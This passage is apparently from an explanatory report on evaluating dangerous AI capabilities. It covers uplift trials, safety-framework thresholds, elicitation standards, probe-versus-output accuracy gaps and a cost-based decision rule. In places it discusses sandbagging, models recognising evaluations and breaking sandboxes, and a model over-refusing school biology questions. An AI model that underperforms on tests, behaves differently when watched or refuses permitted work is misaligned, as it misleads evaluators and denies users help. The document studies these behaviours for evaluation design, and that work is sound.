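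Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with models got further on most of the intermediate steps, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

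This is weak evidence that models made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because later models, better tools or more skilled users could change it.

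Results on computer-based tasks were very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the best help the models could give. A test of assisted novices can therefore also underestimate what a more skilled user would achieve.

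Missing laboratory skill doesn't account for all of the difference. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reanalysed the trial's records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, participants had to choose suitable materials before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded in the laboratory. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and the success rate among those 29 was 41%. The lower rate makes practical skill look like the main barrier because it includes people who hadn't used the right materials and method.

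Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the 1.4-fold estimate can't be used as a limit for current models. But knowledge doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested agents on 20 real laboratory decisions about which experiment to run next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they weren't applying. The benchmark is small and comes from a company with an interest in the field, but it tests the ability that Li and colleagues said a high WMDP score might not include.

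Success in a laboratory is only a proxy for harm. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold increase in novices' success, in a future repeat of the trial, with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it shows how much the size of an effect can change when it is extrapolated from the laboratory to the world. The invented weapons test has no such conversion from quiz scores to laboratory success, so neither the output's 55% nor the probe's 75% translates directly into a level of risk.

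## What do safety frameworks require evaluators to measure?

The invented developer adds safeguards when a score passes 70%. Real companies publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities call for extra safeguards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks describe what someone could do with a model's help, and evaluators decide which test results would show that the model can provide that help.

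### Thresholds described as harms

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Its first threshold, which the company's other documents call CB-1, concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it by significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists. Anthropic compares this with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, so it can't excuse a new model by pointing out that last year's models gave the same help.

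Both thresholds concern how much help people could get from the model, which neither a probe score nor one poor test result can establish.

The threshold for automated research depends partly on events outside the model. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and AI was plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective scale normally grows 9-fold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. The July update clarified that AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes wouldn't meet this second condition. The same model could therefore meet it in one year and not in another, and evaluators couldn't tell which from its hidden states.

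OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, explaining that "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This judgement is about what the model can do with tools, which a quiz doesn't measure, whether evaluators score the model's output or a probe's.

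OpenAI's framework may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach in a document on how its practices fit Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers only providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to estimating how likely and how severe each systemic risk is. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and human uplift studies among the methods.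 The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was an uplift study because it compared people who had a model with people who didn't.

### How hard evaluators have to try

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. Elicitation must also match what potential misusers could manage and how people are likely to use the model. Examples of elicitation methods include more computation when the model answers, tools, better prompts, fine-tuning, and scaffolding, which is software that guides a model through a long task.

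In all of these examples, the evaluator changes the model or the conditions under which it runs, then looks at what it produces. The Code's rule is therefore about what a model could do with realistic further effort, which is more than it does in a single test and different from what a probe can decode.

Some generous methods suit certain kinds of test better than others. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers includes pass@5 results from tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. That is a fair estimate of the risk when an attacker can tell which attempt worked, as with a computer exploit. But random guessing on a four-option quiz would score 76% at pass@5, enough to cross the hypothetical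 developer's threshold.

OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, according to a passage quoted in ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The framework combines tests that need few resources and can be run often with rarer, more rigorous "deep dives". It also lists sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, as a research category, meaning an area that could pose severe risks but doesn't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI is still developing threat models and elicitation techniques for these areas.

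Anthropic's current policy has no specific elicitation standard. It commits the company to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The first version, from 2023, was more specific and included a figure of 1% of compute for elicitation. Anthropic replaced this in October 2024 with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries, because new research could quickly make a fixed method outdated.

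A general requirement makes it harder to tell when evaluators have done too little. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations under the first version of its policy lacked basic techniques, such as written reasoning or sampling several answers and keeping the best, but it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. Leaving out written reasoning can greatly affect results, however, as it did in Villuri and colleagues' logic test.

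### Safety margins

A framework can allow for under-elicitation by adding safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between current models and dangerous ones. Anthropic later found that it couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques, and that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish one. A later version of the policy called only for model capabilities to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4 sets no numerical margin.

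In practice, Anthropic sometimes accounts for uncertainty when it chooses safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, places both models below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model. It also set its cybersecurity filters more cautiously than it otherwise would have, accepting that they would block some harmless requests.

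OpenAI first warned about Astra in August, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities, based on recent evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI confirmed the level about three weeks later. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, evidence can matter without proving that the model can do something, so a high probe score might contribute to the judgement even if nobody counts it as a capability.

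### What the latest tests measured

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reasons that it performed much like Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that limit its ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training in a simulated influence campaign. Reducing safety training addresses a common reason models withhold answers, and evaluators can score the variant's output without a probe.

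Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models, released in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Testing Fable could make that underlying model look much less capable in biology than testing Mythos would.

For CB-2, Anthropic had teams of experts work with Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes several of the results. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model's assessments of novelty were often wrong. The teams also had trouble with the software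 around the model, so the results may understate what it could do with better tools.

Zvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks what result would have crossed the threshold. The question is fair because a better feasibility score and a larger time saving could both count, and nobody has published a rule for combining them. A probe would not help much here because the teams were writing research plans, which have no answer key.

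The research threshold has a similar problem. METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Zvi objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but METR's estimate concerned a different internal model. A speed-up in research work also can't be compared directly with a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

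### Internal readouts as a check on the test

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't count a probe score as a capability. It mentions mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, only in connection with alignment, where Anthropic plans to use it to assess how its models tend to behave. The policy does allow risk reports to include "other evidence" besides evaluations, so Anthropic could cite a probe result to argue that a model is or isn't dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), connecting looking inside a model with keeping control of it, and preventing misuse with safeguards and how developers test them.

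Internal readouts could also help evaluators decide whether to trust a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two newest models more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it draws on interpretability research, external testing, monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

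Suppose a probe trained to detect signs that the model is treating a prompt as a test flags 80 of the 200 invented weapons questions. The model gets 32 of those right (40%) and 78 of the other 120 (65%), for the same total of 110 (55%). The evaluator now has a reason to doubt the 55%, but the 80 questions may just be harder. The next step would be to put them into more realistic prompts and ask them again. If accuracy on them rose to 65%, the model would get 130 questions right and its overall score would also be 65%. The probe would have helped improve the estimate, but the new score would still count only the model's own answers.

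A probe for correct answers could serve the same purpose. If it did far better than the model on weapons questions but not on ordinary chemistry, an evaluator might suspect sandbagging or lingering effects of refusal training. A gap alone would be weak evidence, because Park and colleagues found large gaps in models that nobody had trained to hide anything.

### Who can run a probe?

Anyone with enough computing power can probe a model whose weights are public, and most experiments on probe-output gaps use such models. The developer of a closed model decides what outsiders can measure.

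| Access | What an evaluator can measure |
|---|---|
| Text from the public service | Output accuracy with safeguards on |
| Text from a version without safeguards | Output accuracy with fewer refusals and blocked requests |
| Output probabilities | Margins, cutoffs and letter preferences |
| Hidden states | Probe accuracy and lens readings |
| Weights | All of these, and the effects of fine-tuning and edits |

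Even output accuracy can be hard for outside evaluators to measure. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2's filters block a biology request, Anthropic serves a reply from Opus 5 instead. Someone testing Fable through the public service could end up scoring another model's answers.

Outside organisations sometimes get better access. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic also gave METR internal data and interviews with its researchers for a report on the pace of the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes this access. He mentions benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of their progress, but not hidden states. He also accepts that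 Anthropic's many redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

Anthropic's policy also provides for external review of its risk reports, and requires it when a report covers a model past the research threshold and has significant redactions. Reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed and publish their comments. The process does not guarantee them access to the model's hidden states, so they could criticise a probe result in the report but might be unable to reproduce it.

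If a framework made probe scores part of a threshold, it would create a serious problem, because a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose a layer, labels and a kind of probe that gave a low score. Outsiders can repeat a test of written answers if the company gives them access to the same version of the model, but to check a probe score they would also need the model's hidden states.

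## How should an estimate change when underestimating is the costlier error?

A developer can read its own model's hidden states, so it may have both an output score and a probe score when it decides on safeguards. In the invented weapons test, it could restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one without safeguards. If the second mistake would be far worse, the developer should act at a lower probability of danger. But the severity of the mistake doesn't make the model more likely to be dangerous, so it isn't a reason to report the probe's 75% as the model's capability.

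In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) recommends first estimating a probability from the evidence, then using the costs to choose an action. In one example, a bank decides whether to approve card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. If each payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, the bank should approve the small one and refuse the large one, although both are probably legitimate.

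AI developers often merge the estimate and the decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that they mostly express the risk they will accept as a capability threshold. The invented developer's 70% is one such threshold. Whoever chose it may have set it low to allow for imperfect testing. If so, a developer that also raised the score for safety would be allowing for imperfect testing twice.

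### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that the model can give dangerous help to the people who will have access to it. C_over is the cost of wrongly assuming that it can, and C_under is the cost of wrongly assuming that it can't. Acting as if the model is capable is a mistake only if it is incapable, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Acting as if it is incapable has an expected cost of p × C_under. The developer should act as if the model is capable when

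(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_under

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If the costs are 1 and 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A developer that is 94% sure its model is harmless should still add the safeguards. The same rule can also give a threshold above 50%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to donated kidneys, which a hospital system can offer in the usual order or out of sequence. In the paper's main results, wrongly taking a kidney out of sequence costs half as much as wrongly leaving it in. A kidney therefore stays in sequence only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

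The 5% is a probability that the model is dangerous, so the developer can't compare it with the output's 55% or the probe's 75%, which are shares of questions answered correctly.

Elkan warns that people often measure different costs from different baselines. Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit whether or not the model needs them, and would prevent 20 units of expected harm if the model is capable. Then C_over is 1, and C_under is 19 because a developer that wrongly omits the safeguards suffers 20 units of harm but saves 1 unit. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, C_under falls to 9 and the threshold rises to 10%, so the developer needs more confidence that the model is capable to justify using them.

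The size of the harm also depends on what the model is compared with. Many developers count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can grow without anyone noticing.

No formula can determine how bad each error is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some people would rather put up with burdensome audits of safe systems, and others with light audits of dangerous ones. A company that pays for safeguards may also weigh the two errors differently from the public that would suffer the harm. Others can apply their own weights if the company publishes its probability separately, but not if it publishes only a score already adjusted for caution.

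### What a high probe score adds

The numbers in this case are invented. Before looking at any probe, the developer thinks there is a 4% chance that its model is capable of giving dangerous help, which is below the 5% threshold for adding safeguards. The developer then trains a probe, which gets a high score. Ninety percent of capable models would produce a score that high, but some incapable ones would too. The table follows 1,000 models like this one, 40 of them capable, under two assumptions about how many incapable models would score that high.

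| | High score in 50% of incapable models | High score in 85% of incapable models |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models with a high score | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Incapable models with a high score | 480 of 960 | 816 of 960 |
| Probability of capability after a high score | 36/516 = 7.0% | 36/852 = 4.2% |
| Above the 5% threshold? | Yes | No |

The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more common high scores are in capable models than in incapable ones. If 90% of capable models and 50% of incapable models get high scores, the ratio is 1.8, but it falls to about 1.06 if 85% of incapable models get them. Raising the probability that a model is capable from 4% to 5% requires a ratio of at least 1.26, so no more than about 71% of incapable models can get high scores.

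When underestimating is the worse error, the developer's threshold for acting is lower, but this doesn't make weak evidence any stronger. Weak evidence can still change the decision if the developer is already close to the threshold. In the first column, the probe changes the decision if C_under is between about 13 and 24 times C_over. In the second, the range is only about 22.7 to 24 times. Outside those ranges, the developer would make the same choice with or without the probe.

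Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same argument about attempts to make models misbehave. An attack's success is no evidence that a model is unsafe if the attack works on 90% of safe models as well as 90% of unsafe ones. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate on unsafe models with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report the rate. The success rate on safe models is harder to measure because it requires models known to lack the capability.

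The 90% and the 50% in the invented case should also come from reference models with output scores similar to the tested model's, because the 4% already reflects that score. Otherwise, the developer would count some of the evidence twice, since models that answer more questions correctly tend to have better probe scores.

Reference sets can also mislead if they contain a larger share of capable models than the real population does. In a set with equal numbers of capable and incapable models, a high probe score would mean a 64% chance of capability under the first assumption. In a population where only 4% of models are capable, the same score would mean a 7% chance. Elkan derives a formula for this correction. The developer converts the 64% to odds, divides by the odds in the reference set (1 to 1), and multiplies by the odds in the real population (1 to 24).

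Repeating the weaker evidence can make it look stronger than it is. Suppose the developer trains probes on ten layers and all ten get high scores. The last nine scores may add almost nothing to the first, because the probes use the same questions and neighbouring layers. Treating the scores as independent would mean applying the ratio of 1.06 ten times, which would raise the probability from 4% to about 6.9%, above the threshold. Kaur similarly warns that experts who try a hundred prompts in a row, adjusting each one to the previous reply, have run only one trial.

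### The case for taking the higher score

Supporters of the higher score could object that nobody knows these rates. A developer can choose a prior of 1% as easily as 4%, and it has a commercial reason to choose the lower one. With a prior of 1%, safeguards would be justified only if a high probe score that appears in 90% of capable models appeared in fewer than about 17% of incapable ones. The rule "use whichever score is higher" requires no prior, so it gives developers less room to choose assumptions that favor them.

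The output score is also only a lower bound on what users could get from the model. A developer can lift unnecessary restrictions later but can't take back published weights. A low output score also calls for caution because the model might have deliberately underperformed on the test.

Developers have sometimes taken precautions before they were sure a model needed them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under a stricter set of protections, the ASL-3 Standard, though it hadn't determined that they were necessary. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the previous model on important tests, and the company couldn't rule out that it needed them. Anthropic also said that starting early let it develop and refine the protections before it had to rely on them.

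This precedent supports early action more than it supports reporting a higher score. Anthropic applied the protections while saying that it had not settled the question. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In both cases, Anthropic could be cautious without changing its estimate.

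### What the higher score costs

In the invented case, acting on every high probe score would catch 36 of the 40 capable models, but it would also raise 480 false alarms under the first assumption and 816 under the second. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* compares policies by adding up the penalties for both kinds of mistake. The same method works here, with a penalty of 1 for each false alarm and 19 for each capable model missed.

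If the developer never added safeguards, the loss from missing the 40 capable models would be 40 × 19, or 760. Acting on high probe scores would reduce the loss to 480 + 4 × 19, or 556, under the first assumption. Under the second, the loss would rise to 816 + 4 × 19, or 892, so the precautionary rule would do worse than ignoring the probe even though missing a capable model is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

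Needless restrictions affect users. In July 2026, people complained that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was blocking school-level biology questions, including one about how caterpillars turn into butterflies. Some threatened to cancel their subscriptions, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). The model's message described the safeguards as "intentionally broad". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that Anthropic had accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

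In August, after several weeks of rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to another model by about 85% in testing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that the filters still barred work with both helpful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic didn't base these restrictions on a probe score, and it had found in tests that the model could significantly help an attacker. But the episode shows that C_over isn't negligible and that developers can reduce it. If better targeting also cut the invented developer's C_over by 85%, from 1 to 0.15, and the safeguards still prevented 20 units of harm, the threshold would drop from 5% to 0.75%, making it sensible to act on much weaker suspicions.

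Counting probe scores could also damage trust in evaluations. If a developer reports 75% and users find that the model gets 55%, those users may pay less attention to the next report. The higher score can also hide progress. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models that Park and colleagues tested, output accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 23 points, but probe accuracy rose by only about 10. Someone who recorded only the higher score for each model would have missed more than half of the improvement in output accuracy.

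A rule designed for caution can also make people less careful when the probe score is low. Suppose the prior probability that a model is capable is 8%, which is high enough for the developer to add safeguards. The probe score is then low, as it would be for half of all incapable models. If the developer believes that only 10% of capable models get low scores, its estimate falls to 1.7% and it drops the safeguards. If the true figure is 40%, perhaps because many capable models store the answers in a form that a linear probe can't read, the estimate should have been 6.5% and the developer should have kept the safeguards.

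Low scores on the longer paths in the maze task could easily mislead. Both the margin and the probe were close to chance on these paths, but Villuri and colleagues describe them as paths the model can't track silently. We can't infer from these scores what the model could do if it wrote down its position after each move.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) leaves open how auditors should weigh tests that give a lower bound on danger against tests that give an upper bound. An upper bound would help auditors rule out a danger. A low probe score can't do this, and neither can the higher of two scores when both are lower bounds.

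### A gap as a reason to keep testing

When a gap between probe accuracy and output accuracy is unexplained, a developer can try more elicitation before deciding whether the model has the capability. This is a middle course between crediting the model with the probe's answers and ignoring them. The developer decides in advance how large a gap will trigger further work and how long that work can take, and can keep temporary safeguards in place meanwhile.

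*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests weighing what an evaluation could reveal against the burden of running it, and starting with less burdensome methods. For a probe-output gap, the easiest step is usually to correct the cutoff and any preference for particular answer letters. The developer can then train a classifier on the question text alone, to see how much of the probe's score it can match without the model. If a gap remains, the developer can try worked examples and written reasoning, then fine-tuning and causal tests.

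The earlier costs give a rough idea of when further elicitation is worthwhile. Suppose it costs 0.1 units per model, detects 90% of capable models and wrongly flags 10% of incapable ones, and its errors are independent of the probe's. Under the first assumption, the developer would test the 516 models with high probe scores, at a cost of 51.6 units. It would add needless safeguards to 48 models and miss about 7.6 capable models, 4 because their probe scores were low and 3.6 because the elicitation failed. The total cost is about 244 units, less than half the cost of acting on the probe alone.

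Testing all 1,000 models without a probe would cost 272, so the probe is useful here for choosing which models to test. Under the second assumption, testing only the models with high probe scores would cost about 311, so it would be better to test every model. The probe saves too little testing to make up for the four capable models it screens out.

In the invented weapons test, further elicitation resolved the question because written reasoning raised the output score to 75%. If the score had instead stayed at 60%, with the gap unexplained, how reassuring that was would depend on how often the same methods fail on models that do have the capability. Suppose they fail on 20% of capable reference models and on 95% of incapable ones, where failure is the correct result. The developer's estimate would then fall from 7% to about 1.6%, and it could reasonably skip the extra safeguards. If the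 methods fail on 80% of capable models, the estimate falls only to about 5.9%, which is still above the threshold.

Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", and accepts imperfect elicitation if the developer keeps a safety margin. An evaluator can allow for that imperfection by assuming a higher failure rate in the decision rule. This is more transparent than adding points to the model's score, because other people can see the assumption and test it.

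### A format for reporting the result

Kaur proposes a template for reporting tests in which a model does nothing harmful. Its entries include the number of independent trials, the success rate against a positive control and the strongest claim the result supports. A report on a probe can be much shorter. The table below has six entries for Qwen3-0.6B, using Villuri and colleagues' test of whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

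| Entry | Result for Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|
| Output accuracy | 50.0% on 1,200 conclusions, half of them true. The model answered YES every time. |
| Corrected margin | 81.0%, with one cutoff fitted on other logical structures. Margin AUC: 0.887. |
| Best elicited score | 90.2%, with up to 2,048 tokens of written reasoning. Four worked examples gave 81.4% on 1,120 conclusions. |
| Probe score with controls | 89.8% on logical structures left out of training. Probe AUC: 0.964. Control AUCs: 0.759 for word overlap, 0.642 for a separate text encoder, 0.817 for a probe without the premises. |
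| Causal result | None. The researchers did not test whether changing the signal inside the model changes its answers. |
| Wording of the claim | "With written reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B correctly judges about 90% of conclusions in synthetic English logic problems of this kind. When asked for a one-word answer, it always says YES." |

The first three entries come from the model's own output, so they show how much of the gap an evaluator can close without a probe. A report should also state the marking rule, because the 81.4% for worked examples comes from marking the model's full replies, while marking only the first token gives 81.9%.

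The probe score should appear with its controls because readers can't interpret it without them. The word-overlap control measures how many words a conclusion shares with its premises, and the text encoder is a general-purpose model that converts text into vectors. Both do much worse than the probe. The probe does better than either even without the premises, so part of the signal comes from how plausible a conclusion sounds. A selectivity score would also be useful. The researchers chose the probe's layer using only the training structures, so the 0.964 isn't inflated by picking the best layer afterwards.

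An empty causal entry is still informative, but here it doesn't weaken the claim, because that claim is about what the model wrote. If reasoning had stopped at 81%, the report could have added that a linear probe finds the right verdict 89.8% of the time, and that nobody has shown the model can use this information.

The wording of a claim should also match the test. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man who claims he can spot forged Ming vases. If evaluators test him only on Yuan dynasty vases, his success is evidence about Ming vases only as far as the two kinds are similar. Likewise, 1,200 artificial problems with 30 logical structures can't support the claim that Qwen3-0.6B "can reason logically".

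Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. The second matters in the weapons test, so the claim should say which users the evaluators had in mind and what tools and access those users would have. A separate statement about the decision should give the prior, the two error rates and how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Someone who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad, rather than 19, can then apply a 1% threshold to the same probability.
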